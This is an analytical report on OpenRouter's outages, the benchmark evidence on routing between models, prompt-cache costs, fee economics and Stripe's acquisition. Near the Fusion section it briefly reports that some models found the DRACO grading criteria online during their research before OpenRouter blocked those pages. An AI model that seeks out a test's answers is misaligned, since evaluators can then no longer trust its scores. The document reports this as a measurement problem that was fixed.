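Auto Exacto can also make a task lose its cached prompt. If a provider's results get worse during a long task, OpenRouter may move the task to another provider, which then has to process the whole prompt again. Developers who care more about the cache can turn Auto Exacto off by sorting providers by price.

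### When OpenRouter itself fails

Failover works only while OpenRouter is running. In August 2025 a database problem took down the whole service, including the failover system, for about 50 minutes.

Two more outages followed on 17 and 19 February 2026, lasting 38 and 35 minutes. OpenRouter (2026) traced both to a third-party system that stores copies of customers' API keys. On 17 February, this system lost its connection to OpenRouter's database, and about 20% of requests failed. It reconnected 13 minutes later, but its stored copies were no longer valid, so OpenRouter had to look up every request's key in its database. The database couldn't handle so many lookups, and 80% to 90% of requests failed for the next 25 minutes.

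Many customers received the message "User not found", which normally means a key is wrong. Some spent time looking for a mistake in their own settings. The message can also make an outage worse for an app, because many programs retry when a service is unavailable but give up when it rejects their key.

OpenRouter's engineers misread the first outage too. They blamed an attacker who was flooding the service with traffic at the time, but the same failure happened two days later without an attack. OpenRouter then limited how many lookups could reach the database at once, corrected the error message, and promised a backup for the stored keys.

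Shorter interruptions have continued. IsDown's *[Automated] Chat (/api/v1/chat/completions) is inaccessible* (2026) records that apps couldn't reach OpenRouter's main chat service for about 13 minutes on 23 July. Pingoru's *OpenRouter Outage History* counts seven outages since 14 April 2026, totalling 7 hours and 13 minutes. That total overstates the effect on ordinary requests, because 2 hours and 44 minutes of it came from a video generation and batch job problem on 4 September.

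A firm that can't accept these interruptions needs a direct connection to at least one provider and code that switches to it when OpenRouter stops responding. The firm then has to maintain a second account and a second integration.

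## Does routing between models save money without losing quality?

Choosing a cheaper model often saves a lot of money with little loss of quality. Much less evidence supports having software make this choice separately for each request. In independent tests, many automatic routers did no better than simple rules, such as always using one good model, and earlier versions of OpenRouter's Auto Router did worse.

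Casado expects OpenRouter to find customers the best models and providers "on a second-to-second basis". Choosing between providers of the same model is easier than choosing between models, because the providers' answers should be nearly the same. To choose between models, a router has to predict which one will succeed, usually before any of them has produced an answer.

### When a cheap model is good enough

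An expensive model is worth using if it prevents enough errors to cover its higher price. Let p be a model's chance of giving a correct answer, c its price for the request, and L what a wrong answer costs the customer. The expensive model is the better choice when:

(p of expensive model − p of cheap model) × L > c of expensive model − c of cheap model

*SWE-Router* (2026), a study of routing for coding agents, uses an equivalent rule. It converts each model's cost to the same scale as the model's estimated chance of success, subtracts the cost from that chance, and picks the model with the higher result.

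Suppose the contract-summary firm can use an expensive model at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, or a cheap one at a tenth of those prices. A typical lease takes 6,000 tokens to read and 500 to summarize, which costs 2.55 cents on the expensive model and 0.26 cents on the cheap one. Four in five leases are easy, and the cheap model gets 98% of these right, compared with 99% for the expensive one. On the hard leases, the cheap model gets 58% right and the expensive one 84%. A wrong summary costs the firm $1, made up of about 97 cents for an employee's time and the rest for a retry on the expensive model.

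For easy leases, the expensive model prevents one error per hundred leases. That is worth 1 cent per lease, less than the 2.3 cents the model adds to the price. For hard leases, it prevents 26 errors per hundred, worth 26 cents per lease, so the firm should pay for it.

| Choice for 1,000 leases | Inference bill | Wrong summaries | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model for all | $2.55 | 100 | $102.55 |
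| Expensive model for all | $25.50 | 40 | $65.50 |
| Router that sorts perfectly | $7.14 | 48 | $55.14 |
| Router that misses 50 of the 200 hard leases | $5.99 | 61 | $66.99 |

Perfect sorting cuts the inference bill by 72% but the total cost by only 16%, because errors cost this firm more than tokens do. Routing stops saving money once the router sends about 44 of the 200 hard leases to the cheap model. The worse router has the lower inference bill, so a firm that looked only at that bill would prefer it.

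The cost of an error matters as much as the router's skill. If a wrong summary costs less than about 9 cents, the firm should use the cheap model for everything. If it costs more than about $2.30, the firm should use the expensive model even for easy leases. Routing can help only when the cost of an error is between those two amounts.

### Classifiers, cascades and panels

Many routers are classifiers that read a request and predict which model will answer it well. RouteLLM, from 2024, learned from people's preferences between pairs of answers. It chooses between one stronger and one weaker model, according to *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A classifier adds little cost or delay, but it bases its prediction only on the request.

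A cascade runs the cheap model first, checks its answer, and uses the expensive model only if the check fails. The check is done on a real answer, but when it fails, the customer pays for both models and waits for both. In the lease example, a cascade with a free check would cost less than using the expensive model alone as long as fewer than 90% of leases were sent on to it. If the expensive model did the checking, reading each lease and summary would cost 1.95 cents, and the cascade would save money only if it sent on fewer than about 13%. Cascades therefore suit work that a program can check cheaply, such as code with automatic tests.

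A panel sends the same request to several models and has one model merge their answers. This costs more than using any one of those models, so it saves money only if it replaces a model that costs more than the whole panel.

### How routers did in independent tests

Some routers save money with little loss of quality. For *RouterArena*, Lu and colleagues tested 12 routers on 8,400 questions from 44 subject categories. Two of them, vLLM Semantic Router and CARROT, cost about 35% less than the best model available to them and lost less than 2% in accuracy. Most of the others used their strongest model so often that they saved little, and one cost almost four times as much as its best model for the same accuracy. Not Diamond, whose software OpenRouter once used, came last overall because it often chose expensive models. Typos and rewording in the questions also changed many routers' choices.

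*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similar savings. It tested routers with 13 leading models on ten sets of questions and compared them with GPT-5, the most accurate single model in the group. The best routers scored up to 4% higher than GPT-5, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several others never matched it. OpenRouter's Auto Router scored 24.7% lower than GPT-5, although it chose from a different and much larger group of models that the researchers couldn't change.

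The routers that did well had been trained on questions from the same sets as the test questions, and a company's own requests may look quite different. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) measured how well software could rank questions by difficulty, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The method they chose for their own router scored 0.59 on familiar categories of question but 0.12 on categories it had not seen in training. The contract-summary firm could train a router on its own leases, but it would first have to grade several models' summaries of them, and it might then find that one cheap model is good enough.

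More complicated routers also had little advantage over simple ones. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) compared 21 methods on five benchmarks and found an average gap of only 0.22 percentage points between first and fifth place. Nearest neighbour, which simply looks up similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them, came second, 0.06 points behind the winner.

All the methods fell far short of a perfect choice. Researchers can work out what a perfect router would score because they have every model's graded answer to every question. Such a router gets a question right whenever at least one model does. In *The Routing Plateau*, the best routers scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below this ceiling, depending on the benchmark. Li and colleagues found a similar gap in a separate test of 20 small models, whose average scores *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists:

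| Way of choosing among 20 small models | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
| Best single model for everything | 68.0% |
| Best router tested | 71.9% |
| Best model for each set of questions, picked in hindsight | 73.1% |
| Perfect choice for each question | 91.6% |

The best router achieved only about a sixth of the possible improvement over the best single model. It did slightly worse than a rule that picks one model for each set of questions. This suggests that routers mostly learn which model is good at mathematics or code, and learn very little about the particular question.

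Lucky guesses explain some of the gap, since one of 20 models may well guess a multiple-choice answer the others miss. But when Lu, Zhang and colleagues ran each model ten times on one benchmark and took the majority result, 93% of the gap remained. They think routers learn which models are strong in general and then pick the wrong model for questions that only a few can answer. Ten times as much training data and larger, better-trained software for reading the questions together raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

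### Commercial routers against a coin flip

Wang and colleagues at Fastino Labs compared commercial routers with a simpler baseline, which sent each question at random to one of two good models, the cheap Gemini 3.7 Flash or the expensive Claude Opus 5. By changing the share that went to Opus 5, they could match the cost of any router. A router that does worse than this mix has either a poor selection of models or a poor way of sorting questions.

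A test in late August 2026 compared six routers in 14 settings, using 800 questions from 17 benchmarks. The questions included coding, mathematics, office work and tool use. No router beat the random mix.

| Router and setting | Cost per 1,000 questions | Correct | Compared with random mix at same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter Auto, medium | $42.95 | 76.1% | −5.5 points |
| OpenRouter Auto, extra high | $59.04 | 78.5% | −3.3 points |
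| OpenRouter Auto beta, medium | $9.54 | 73.5% | −7.7 points |
| OpenRouter Auto beta, extra high | $56.62 | 79.8% | −2.0 points |
| Microsoft Azure, quality | $52.09 | 79.3% | −2.2 points |
| Not Diamond, quality | $27.41 | 77.2% | −4.1 points |
| vLLM Semantic Router | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 points |

The vLLM router's result was within the margin of error, but it had been trained on the researchers' own training questions. All six OpenRouter settings did worse than the random mix, by 2.0 to 8.8 points. At $10 per thousand questions, the random mix answered 81.2% correctly, more than OpenRouter's best setting did at over five times the price.

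The comparison puts the routers at somewhat of a disadvantage. The researchers chose their two models after testing 26, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had come out only 12 days before they tested the routers. OpenRouter's settings scored 1.0 to 6.1 points below a random mix of two older models from the GPT-5.6 family, and the smallest gap was within the margin of error. The researchers also tested the Auto Router that OpenRouter replaced in November, and no one seems to have independently tested the new one yet.

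The way people score routers may be part of the problem, because a router can look efficient in a test by using the strong model where it is cheap to run, even if customers need it more elsewhere. Wang and colleagues paired a very weak model with Opus 5 and sent Opus 5 the 20% of questions expected to have the shortest answers. The pair got 59.5% right for $1.03 per thousand questions. Sending Opus 5 the hardest 20% instead raised the score by only 1.6 points and cost more than 60 times as much, because hard questions tend to need long answers and both models often get them wrong.

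Wang and colleagues built a router that sent harder questions to Opus 5, but it was no more accurate than the random mix. Routing had little room to improve on using Gemini 3.7 Flash alone, which was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less. By the rule above, using Opus 5 for all these questions is worth the price only if a wrong answer costs at least 60 times as much as an Opus 5 answer.

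They also found little benefit from a long list of models. Even a router that knew how hard each question was would have gained at most one point from having more than two models. OpenRouter's customers may still want access to 400 models to find the right two and replace them when better ones appear.

The makers of LiteLLM, gateway software that competes with OpenRouter, have published a more favourable result for one of their own routers. In LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark*, a router that used the meaning of each request to choose among three Gemini models saved about 58% and did significantly better than a shuffled set of choices with the same cost. It got 82 of 90 exact-answer questions right. A second LiteLLM router, which scored each request's complexity by fixed rules, got 71 right and didn't beat the shuffled choices. The test was small and run by a company with a stake in the result,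 but it included the right comparison and suggests that some routers can beat chance when the available models differ enough.

### OpenRouter's Fusion test

OpenRouter also sells Fusion, a panel of several models that research a question on the web in parallel. A judge model then compares their answers, noting where they agree, where they contradict each other and what they miss. A final model uses this analysis to write the answer.

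Thomas's *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* reports OpenRouter's own test on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks from the AI search company Perplexity. The tasks cover ten areas, including law, medicine and finance, and each has about 39 grading criteria. Answers lose marks for errors such as dangerous medical advice. An AI model graded every answer three times.

| Models | DRACO score |
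|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, merged | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 run twice, merged | 65.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 alone | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, merged | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 alone | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 43.1% |

The panel of three cheaper models beat both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but it still needed an expensive model, because Opus 4.8 merged the answers for every panel. Thomas put the cheaper panel's total cost at half that of Fable 5. Fable 5 is much more expensive than GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, so the panel may have cost more than either.

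A customer who mainly wanted to save money could have used DeepSeek V4 Pro alone, which scored about the same as GPT-5.5. The panel scored 4.4 points higher than DeepSeek alone, but the customer also had to pay for two more models and the merging.

Much of the improvement seems to come from making several attempts and combining them. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points when OpenRouter ran it twice and merged the results, scoring slightly higher than the cheap panel of three different models. Thomas accepted that merging accounts for a meaningful part of the gain, but argued that using different models also helps. The scores for pairs support this, since Opus 4.8 did better when paired with GPT-5.5 (67.6%) than with itself.

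Small differences in the table mean little. Fable 5's scores cover only 93 of the 100 tasks because its content filters blocked the other seven. Changing the grading model can shift DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points, although the order of the systems stays fairly stable. Thomas suggested that a limit on tool use may have lowered Opus 4.8's score, and a panel could ease that limit if each member had its own allowance.

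At first, some models found the grading criteria online during their research. OpenRouter blocked those pages before it produced the published scores.

The test provides little evidence about other kinds of work. Thomas wrote that Fusion is no replacement for a coding model and that DRACO doesn't include the kind of long tasks Fable 5 does best. Fusion also often takes two to three times as long as an ordinary request. That may be fine for a research report, but the contract-summary firm's customers probably wouldn't wait that long for a summary of a routine lease.

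### The cost of changing models during a task

Most of these tests used separate questions, so they left out the savings agents get from the prompt cache. For Claude Sonnet, cached tokens cost 10% of the normal input price, according to *MultiTurnRoute* (2026). If the agent switches models, the new model has to read the whole history at full price.

*Cache-Aware Prompt Compression* (2026) notes that several well-known routing studies, including RouteLLM, ignored discounts for cached input and treated each model's price as fixed. In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) analysed 600 runs by coding agents and calculated that 98.6% of the input tokens could come from the cache. Charging all of them at the normal price would make a run look about seven times as expensive as it was. That is close to the best case for caching. If the cache worked half as well, the same mistake would overstate the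 cost by only 45%.

Switching an agent to a model with lower prices can cost more if the new model hasn't cached the agent's history. Suppose the history is 50,000 tokens and the current model charges $3 per million input tokens, or $0.30 if they are cached. Reading the cached history for the next step costs 1.5 cents. A second model charges $0.60 per million, 80% less than the first model's uncached price, but reading the history without a cache would cost 3 cents. If the step also produces 500 tokens of output, at $15 per million on the first model and $3 on the second, the total is 2.25 cents on the first and 3.15 cents on the second, which is 40% more.

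Kumar and Pandey show that handing one step to a cheaper model saves on input only if that model's normal input price is below the expensive model's cached price. In the example, the cheaper model's input price would have to be below $0.30.

A permanent switch can save money because the new model builds its own cache. If it also charges a tenth of its normal price for cached tokens, each later step in the example costs about 0.45 cents instead of 2.25, and the savings cover the cost of switching by the second step. Switching repeatedly is expensive if each model has to read the history again.

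Switching models may cost less than it seems if the old cache is still there when the agent returns to the first model. LiteLLM's *Prompt Caching* reports that routing with caching cost 37.4% less than caching on one fixed model across 95 real agent sessions, and 68.7% less in a simulation of ordinary chats. These figures show that changing models needn't cancel the savings, but they come from a company that offers a router and don't measure whether the cheaper models did the work as well.

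The best time to switch models is probably early in a task. *SWE-Router* points out that a coding task's difficulty often becomes clear only after a few steps, once the agent has seen the files and the errors. An agent could start on a cheap model and move to a stronger one while its history is still short. Those first steps also give the router some of the evidence that a classifier lacks.

OpenRouter's documentation has warned that choosing a new model at each turn leads to "wasted prompt cache". Developers can label requests from the same session, which helps the router keep them on one model, according to OpenRouter's *prompt caching*. Even so, the current Auto Router's default setting costs more per task than the previous version did, because it can pick from a wider range of models. OpenRouter advises customers who want to stay close to their old costs to choose the low cost tier.

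## How does OpenRouter earn money, and what would justify the price?

OpenRouter charges most customers a 5.5% fee when they buy credit. Its annualised revenue was about $140 million in July 2026, so the reported $7.5 billion price was about 54 times revenue. OpenRouter's own profits could eventually justify that price, but its customers' spending would probably have to grow at least fourfold while the fee stayed close to 5.5%.

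Because the fee is a percentage, OpenRouter earns less when routing saves a customer money. If the contract-summary firm cuts its monthly inference bill from $1,000 to $300 by moving to a cheaper model, OpenRouter's fee falls from $55 to $16.50. OpenRouter earns more only if lower prices lead customers to use much more inference.

### What customers pay

OpenRouter's *Pricing* lists these plans:

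| Plan | Fee | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Free | none | more than 25 free models, 50 requests a day |
| Standard | 5.5% of credit purchased | no commitment |
| Business | 8% of credit purchased | can keep requests inside the EU or the US, no monthly minimum |
| Enterprise | set by contract | price depends on volume, prepaid credit and annual commitments |

Small purchases can cost proportionally more. According to OpenRouter's *Simplifying Our Platform Fee* (2025), the company introduced the 5.5% rate with a minimum fee of 80 cents, which is 16% of a $5 purchase. It charged 5% for cryptocurrency payments.

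The main fees didn't change when Stripe took over. OpenRouter's *Run inference in a region you choose* listed the same 5.5% and 8% fees on 7 November, three days before Stripe announced it had completed the purchase. OpenRouter still charged those fees on 24 November.

For Standard and Business customers who bring their own key, OpenRouter charges nothing on the first $25,000 of inference each month and 5% above that. It calculates both the free allowance and the fee from its list prices, not from what the customer pays the provider. A company that uses $100,000 of inference a month at list prices, with a negotiated 20% discount, would pay the provider $80,000 and OpenRouter 5% of $75,000, or $3,750. That fee is 4.7% of what the company pays the provider.

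From October 2025, OpenRouter's free allowance was a million requests a month for each customer, according to its *1 million free BYOK requests per month* (2025). Coplay's *OpenRouter drops fees in response to Vercel's AI Gateway* interpreted this as a response to a rival gateway that adds no markup. By August 2026, OpenRouter had replaced this allowance with one based on cost, as it noted in *October 2025 BYOK platform fee update*.

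The two limits are almost the same for the contract-summary firm, because a million leases at 2.55 cents each cost $25,500. But if each step of a coding agent costs 15 cents, the old limit covered $150,000 of inference a month, six times as much as the new one.

OpenRouter may also earn money from provider discounts. If a provider sold it inference at 3% below list price and OpenRouter charged customers the full price, it would earn another $30 on every $1,000, adding more than half to what it earns from the standard fee. Casado describes the early discounts from pooling customers as a benefit to small developers. OpenRouter says customers pay provider rates, but that doesn't show whether OpenRouter pays those rates itself.

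### How fast revenue has grown

OpenRouter doesn't seem to have published its revenue, so the figures come from analysts and unnamed people. Asplund of Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimated in *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* that annualised revenue was $19 million at the end of 2025 and $50 million in March 2026. Marks dates the $50 million figure to April.

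The Information reported about $140 million a year in late July, or roughly $12 million a month, citing one person who knew OpenRouter's finances. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* gives the same figure, but Asplund wrote it after The Information's report and may have relied on it. Sacra estimates $160 million for August in its company profile.

| Month | Annualised revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
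| May 2025 | about $5 million | Sacra |
| October 2025 | $10 million | Marks |
| December 2025 | $19 million | Asplund |
| March or April 2026 | $50 million | Asplund, Marks |
| July 2026 | $140 million | The Information, Asplund |
| August 2026 | $160 million | Sacra |

Revenue grew by about 29% a month from March to July, then by 14% in August. One month of an outside estimate isn't enough to show a lasting slowdown, but the change illustrates how much the choice of month matters when a company grows this fast.

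The $140 million of annualised revenue is almost certainly OpenRouter's fees, not its customers' total spending. The Information also reported that serving customers cost OpenRouter 28.5% of revenue, leaving about $100 million of annualised gross profit, according to PYMNTS's *Stripe’s OpenRouter Bid 70 Times Company’s Annual Revenue*. If revenue included the money OpenRouter passes on to providers, those costs would be close to 95% of revenue.

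Even for a fee business, 28.5% is surprisingly low, because part of the fee normally goes to card processing. Stripe's standard US price is 2.9% plus 30 cents per online card payment, which would be about $3.36, or 61%, of OpenRouter's $5.50 fee on a $100 credit purchase. OpenRouter may have negotiated a much lower rate, or its largest customers may pay by bank transfer. It could also have other income, such as provider discounts, or count card fees as a different kind of cost.

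### How the price compares with revenue

| Reported price | Multiple of $140 million | Multiple of $160 million |
|---|---|---|
| $7 billion | 50 | 44 |
| $7.5 billion | 54 | 47 |
| $8 billion | 57 | 50 |
| $10 billion, the July estimate | 71 | 63 |

These are high multiples even for an AI company. SpaceX bought the coding app Cursor for $60 billion, about 22 times its March annualised revenue of $2.7 billion. At the same multiple, OpenRouter would have cost $3.1 billion. According to The Information, OpenRouter probably had better economics than Cursor, and a company that keeps more of its revenue as profit deserves a higher multiple. But OpenRouter's margins would have to be far higher than Cursor's to explain, on their own, a multiple of 54 instead of 22, so Stripe must also have been paying for growth.

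Another comparison is OpenRouter's funding round in May, which valued the company at $1.3 billion, or 26 times the $50 million revenue figure. Stripe's price about three months later was 5.8 times as high, because revenue had risen 2.8-fold and the multiple had roughly doubled. The May investors may have agreed their price some weeks before the announcement, when revenue was lower, in which case their multiple was above 26. Even so, Stripe paid considerably more per dollar of revenue than those investors had, perhaps because it wanted control of the company or because other buyers were interested.

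### What customers spend

If OpenRouter kept 5.5% of all spending, $140 million of revenue would mean about $2.5 billion of customer spending a year:

$140 million ÷ 0.055 = $2.55 billion

OpenRouter handles 10 trillion tokens a day, or 3,650 trillion a year. Dividing the spending by the yearly volume gives an average price of about $0.70 per million tokens. GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model, cost $2 per million tokens read and $12 per million written after a price cut in July. OpenRouter's average is lower because customers use many cheap models, and because agents read more tokens than they write, often from a discounted cache.

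The $0.70 is a rough estimate, and several things could move it:

- Free models use tokens but bring in no money. If 30% of the tokens were free, the average price of the rest would be $1.00.
- Customers with their own keys may pay OpenRouter nothing, although their tokens can still count towards its volume.
- Enterprise discounts lower the average fee, so the same revenue would mean more spending. At an average fee of 4%, customers would be spending $3.5 billion. The 8% Business plan has the opposite effect.
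- The revenue figure is from July and the token figure is from August. Asplund put volume at about 250 trillion tokens a month, which would raise the average to $0.85.

Sacra estimated that OpenRouter's customers were spending $8 million a month on 8.4 trillion tokens in May 2025, or $0.95 per million tokens. The average price seems to have fallen by roughly 10% to 25% in a little over a year, while volume grew about thirtyfold.

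Asplund says OpenRouter's revenue per token fell much more steeply, by about 60%, as customers moved to cheap Chinese open-weight models. This doesn't fit Asplund's other figures, in which tokens and revenue both nearly tripled after March, so revenue per token hardly changed. With a 60% drop, revenue would have reached only about $56 million by July. Customers clearly did move to cheaper models, since Chinese ones rose from about 2% of use in mid-2025 to more than half, but agents and new customers may have added enough expensive use to offset the shift.

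### What would justify $7.5 billion

Suppose OpenRouter grows into a mature company that investors value at 25 times its yearly operating profit, and that it keeps half of its revenue as operating profit. To be worth $7.5 billion, it would need:

- operating profit of $7.5 billion ÷ 25 = $300 million
- revenue of $300 million ÷ 0.5 = $600 million
- customer spending of $600 million ÷ 0.055 = $10.9 billion

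That is a little over four times the July level of revenue and spending. The 50% margin is optimistic but possible for a company that spends only 28.5% of revenue on serving customers. It would leave about $129 million a year for salaries, marketing and all other expenses, which is a lot for a company that had 90 employees in August.

Stripe also paid before OpenRouter had earned these profits. If OpenRouter takes three years to reach this stage and Stripe wants a return of 15% a year, the company would need to be worth $11.4 billion by then. That raises the revenue it needs to about $910 million, 6.5 times the July figure.

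Recent growth makes $600 million look close. Starting from August's $160 million, OpenRouter would get there in these times:

| Monthly growth | Time to reach $600 million |
|---|---|
| 29%, as from March to July | 5 months |
| 14%, as in August | 10 months |
| 5% | 27 months |
| 2% | 67 months |

Even if OpenRouter grew only 5% a month, less than half of August's rate, it would reach the target in just over two years. This is probably the best argument for the price. Stripe's price is 54 times revenue, but it would be about 13 times revenue if revenue doubled twice.

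### Growing volume and falling prices

Token volume has grown even faster than revenue. OpenRouter says it has grown at least tenfold every year since the company's founding. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, wrote that volume had doubled about every 11 weeks for three years and reached 75 trillion tokens in the week of 10 August.

Growth like that can't last much longer. Two more years of tenfold growth would take OpenRouter to 1,000 trillion tokens a day. Even at $0.35 per million tokens, half the estimated average, customers would be spending about $128 billion a year. Marks cites a forecast of $255 billion for the entire inference market in 2030.

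The market in the same forecast is easily large enough for $10.9 billion, which would be about 4% of the 2030 total. Current spending through OpenRouter is about 2% of the forecast's implied figure for 2026. But the forecast has the market growing by only 19% a year, so to reach $10.9 billion OpenRouter would have to double its share as well as keep up with the market. Stripe, which has an obvious interest in predicting strong demand, is more hopeful. FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026) reported when the deal closed that Stripe expects inference to become the largest operating cost at knowledge-based companies.

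OpenRouter earns less per request when token prices fall. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by about 80%, three weeks after releasing the family. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) linked the cuts to pressure from cheaper Chinese models. The cost of summarising the 6,000-token lease in 500 tokens on Luna fell from about 0.9 cents to 0.18 cents, so OpenRouter needs five times as many summaries to earn the same fee. In August OpenAI also cut the price of Sol, its strongest GPT-5.6 model, by 20% for tokens read and a third for tokens written, at least until 21 November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

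Marks reports that inference costs fell 1,000-fold between 2022 and 2024, and cites a projection of another 90% drop by 2030. These figures can exaggerate the danger to OpenRouter because they usually measure the price of a fixed level of ability, while customers often spend the savings on stronger models or longer tasks. That would explain why OpenRouter's average price seems to have fallen much less.

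A 90% price drop over five years is about 37% a year. If volume grew tenfold in a year and the average price fell by 37%, revenue would rise more than sixfold. If volume only doubled each year, revenue would rise by 26% a year, and OpenRouter would need almost six years to get from $160 million to $600 million. The acquisition price therefore depends on another year or two of unusually fast growth, though growth could slow well before 2030.

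### Pressure on the fee

Lowering the fee would reduce OpenRouter's gross profit by a larger percentage than its revenue, because its costs would not fall with the fee. If serving costs are 28.5% of a 5.5% fee, OpenRouter spends about 1.6 cents to handle each dollar customers spend on inference and keeps 3.9 cents. With a 3% fee, it would keep 1.4 cents. Revenue per dollar of customer spending would fall by 45% and gross profit by 64%.

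The next table shows how much customers would have to spend for OpenRouter to make $300 million in operating profit. It assumes that serving costs stay at 1.6 cents per dollar and other costs at $129 million.

| Average fee | Customer spending needed | Tokens a day at $0.70 per million | Tokens a day at $0.35 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | $10.9 billion | 43 trillion | 85 trillion |
| 4% | $17.6 billion | 69 trillion | 138 trillion |
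| 3% | $29.9 billion | 117 trillion | 234 trillion |

If OpenRouter charged a 3% fee and the average price were half what it is now, it would need more than 20 times its August volume. It has grown that much before, but from a far smaller base.

Large customers have the most reason to push for a lower fee. A company that spends $10 million a year would pay $550,000 in fees at the standard rate, enough to hire engineers to connect directly to the few providers it uses most. Marks expects model makers and heavy users to have more reason to bypass OpenRouter as it grows. OpenRouter can keep large customers by offering cheaper enterprise contracts, but then its average fee falls as customer spending rises.

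Competitors can also undercut the model maker's own prices. Vercel, whose rival gateway charges no markup, sold GPT-5.6 Sol at half price for a month from 17 August (Zheng 2026, *GPT-5.6 Sol is 50% off on AI Gateway for the next month*). OpenRouter could not pay for a discount like that out of its 5.5% fee, but it cut its own price for Sol the same week (Ray and Scott, *Stripe paid $7B for OpenRouter*), so OpenAI may have been funding the offers.

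However, OpenRouter charges 8% for the Business plan, so it evidently expects some companies to pay extra for controls such as keeping data in Europe. If a quarter of spending were on that plan and the rest on Standard, the average fee would be 6.1%. OpenRouter has also kept its main rate at 5.5% since June 2025, despite free alternatives. Many customers seem to value the convenience, although fast market growth can hide the loss of customers who leave over price.

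Stripe may be willing to let the fee fall. Albergotti called the acquisition price hefty and suggested that routing could become a commodity, but argued that under Stripe, OpenRouter could focus on customer relationships instead of its margin on each request. That might make sense for Stripe as a whole, but OpenRouter's own profits could then no longer justify the price, and Stripe would have to earn the difference from its other products.

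### Paying with Stripe shares

Stripe reportedly paid mostly in its own shares, which were expensive relative to revenue too. Stock Analysis' *Stripe Stock* (2026) puts Stripe's February valuation at 31 times its 2024 revenue. If revenue grew as fast as payment volume in 2025, the valuation was closer to 23 times 2025 revenue.

On that basis, an all-share deal at $7.5 billion would have given OpenRouter's owners shares worth 4.7% of Stripe's valuation in return for a company with about 2% of Stripe's revenue. OpenRouter's revenue would have to grow a little more than twice as much as Stripe's for the two companies' price-to-revenue multiples to match. It had grown 2.8-fold between March and July, so the exchange looks much less extreme than a price of 54 times revenue does.

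The deal is also small enough that overpaying would hurt Stripe without endangering it. If OpenRouter turned out to be worth only $3.1 billion, the value implied by Cursor's multiple, Stripe would have overpaid by $4.4 billion, or 2.8% of its February valuation.

But neither point makes the shares free, because Stripe could have sold them to investors for cash or kept them for another purchase. They may also have been worth more than the February valuation implied. Stock Analysis lists a June price on Hiive, a marketplace for private-company shares, that valued Stripe at $195.5 billion. If the contract priced the shares at their February value, $7.5 billion of them would have been worth $9.2 billion at the June price, or 66 times OpenRouter's revenue.

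The cost grows if Stripe's share price rises. That price has risen by 31% a year on average over the past decade, according to a Stripe letter quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Stripe’s “Singularity” and the Divergence from Adyen*. Three more years at that rate would turn $7.5 billion of shares into $16.9 billion. To be worth that much on the same assumptions, OpenRouter would need about $1.35 billion of revenue, almost ten times what it had in July.

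## What does Stripe gain by owning OpenRouter?

Stripe gains OpenRouter's fees and a role in how companies choose and pay for AI models. Its main stated aim is to show businesses the revenue from each AI task alongside its cost, but it named no product that does this when it completed the purchase in November 2026. Stripe already handled OpenRouter's payments, so most of the benefit beyond the fees depends on what the two companies still have to build.

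### Revenue and cost in one place

Stripe (2026) explained the acquisition in a letter to investors on 19 August. It argued that every business now depends on two digital flows, capital and "intelligence", meaning the work that AI models do for the business. Stripe grew by giving developers a simple way to manage their revenue, and it expects them to need something similar for the models they use.

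Stripe compared the two because both require decisions about cost and return. A business has to judge how much a task is worth, which model can do it, who will pay for it and when. The contract-summary firm buys its OpenRouter credit in advance but may wait a month for its customers to pay, so if it grows quickly, it can run short of cash even when every task is profitable.

In the November statement, Stripe Japan argued that businesses shouldn't just buy the cheapest tokens. A coding agent, a customer-service bot and a fraud detector need different abilities and speeds, and their work is worth different amounts. Many companies handle pricing and invoices separately from buying inference, so they can't easily tell whether a task makes money. Stripe wants to help them track AI spending by department, product and customer, and connect it to revenue.

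Suppose two of the contract-summary firm's customers each pay $20 a month, but one uses $4 of inference and the other uses $35. The firm makes $16 on the first and loses $15 on the second, but its combined accounts show only a $1 profit. The firm could already find this out by labelling each request with the customer's account, but Stripe would save it the work of building and maintaining that system.

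### What Stripe meant by the "singularity"

Stripe told its investors that it had decided the singularity began on 1 January 2026 and had run the company on that basis since. It used the word to mean a sharp upward turn in long-run trends, and its main example was the rate at which people start companies. That is more modest than the usual meaning, a point at which AI improves itself so quickly that people can no longer predict what follows.

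Stripe's Atlas service had set up its 100,000th company and accounted for more than a quarter of new incorporations in Delaware, where many American startups register. The share of Stripe's revenue from AI and cryptocurrency companies was more than doubling each year. Stripe concluded that products for the AI economy would make up a growing part of its business. It also thought it was well placed to sell them because AI agents, like developers, need payment services that software can set up and control.

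Critics mocked the letter's tone and thought "singularity" was too grand a name for a rise in company formation, especially when AI's effect on national productivity and employment was still hard to see. Some of the new companies might never find customers. Fintech Brain Food (2026), a financial technology newsletter, was more sympathetic, calling Stripe's definition sober and saying the company's growth supported it.

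The figures are good evidence that Stripe's business has sped up, but weaker evidence about the economy because, as Stripe acknowledged in the letter, innovative companies are more likely than others to choose it. The case for buying OpenRouter depends only on the narrower claim that AI companies are growing fast and spending heavily on tokens.

### Metronome and Token Billing
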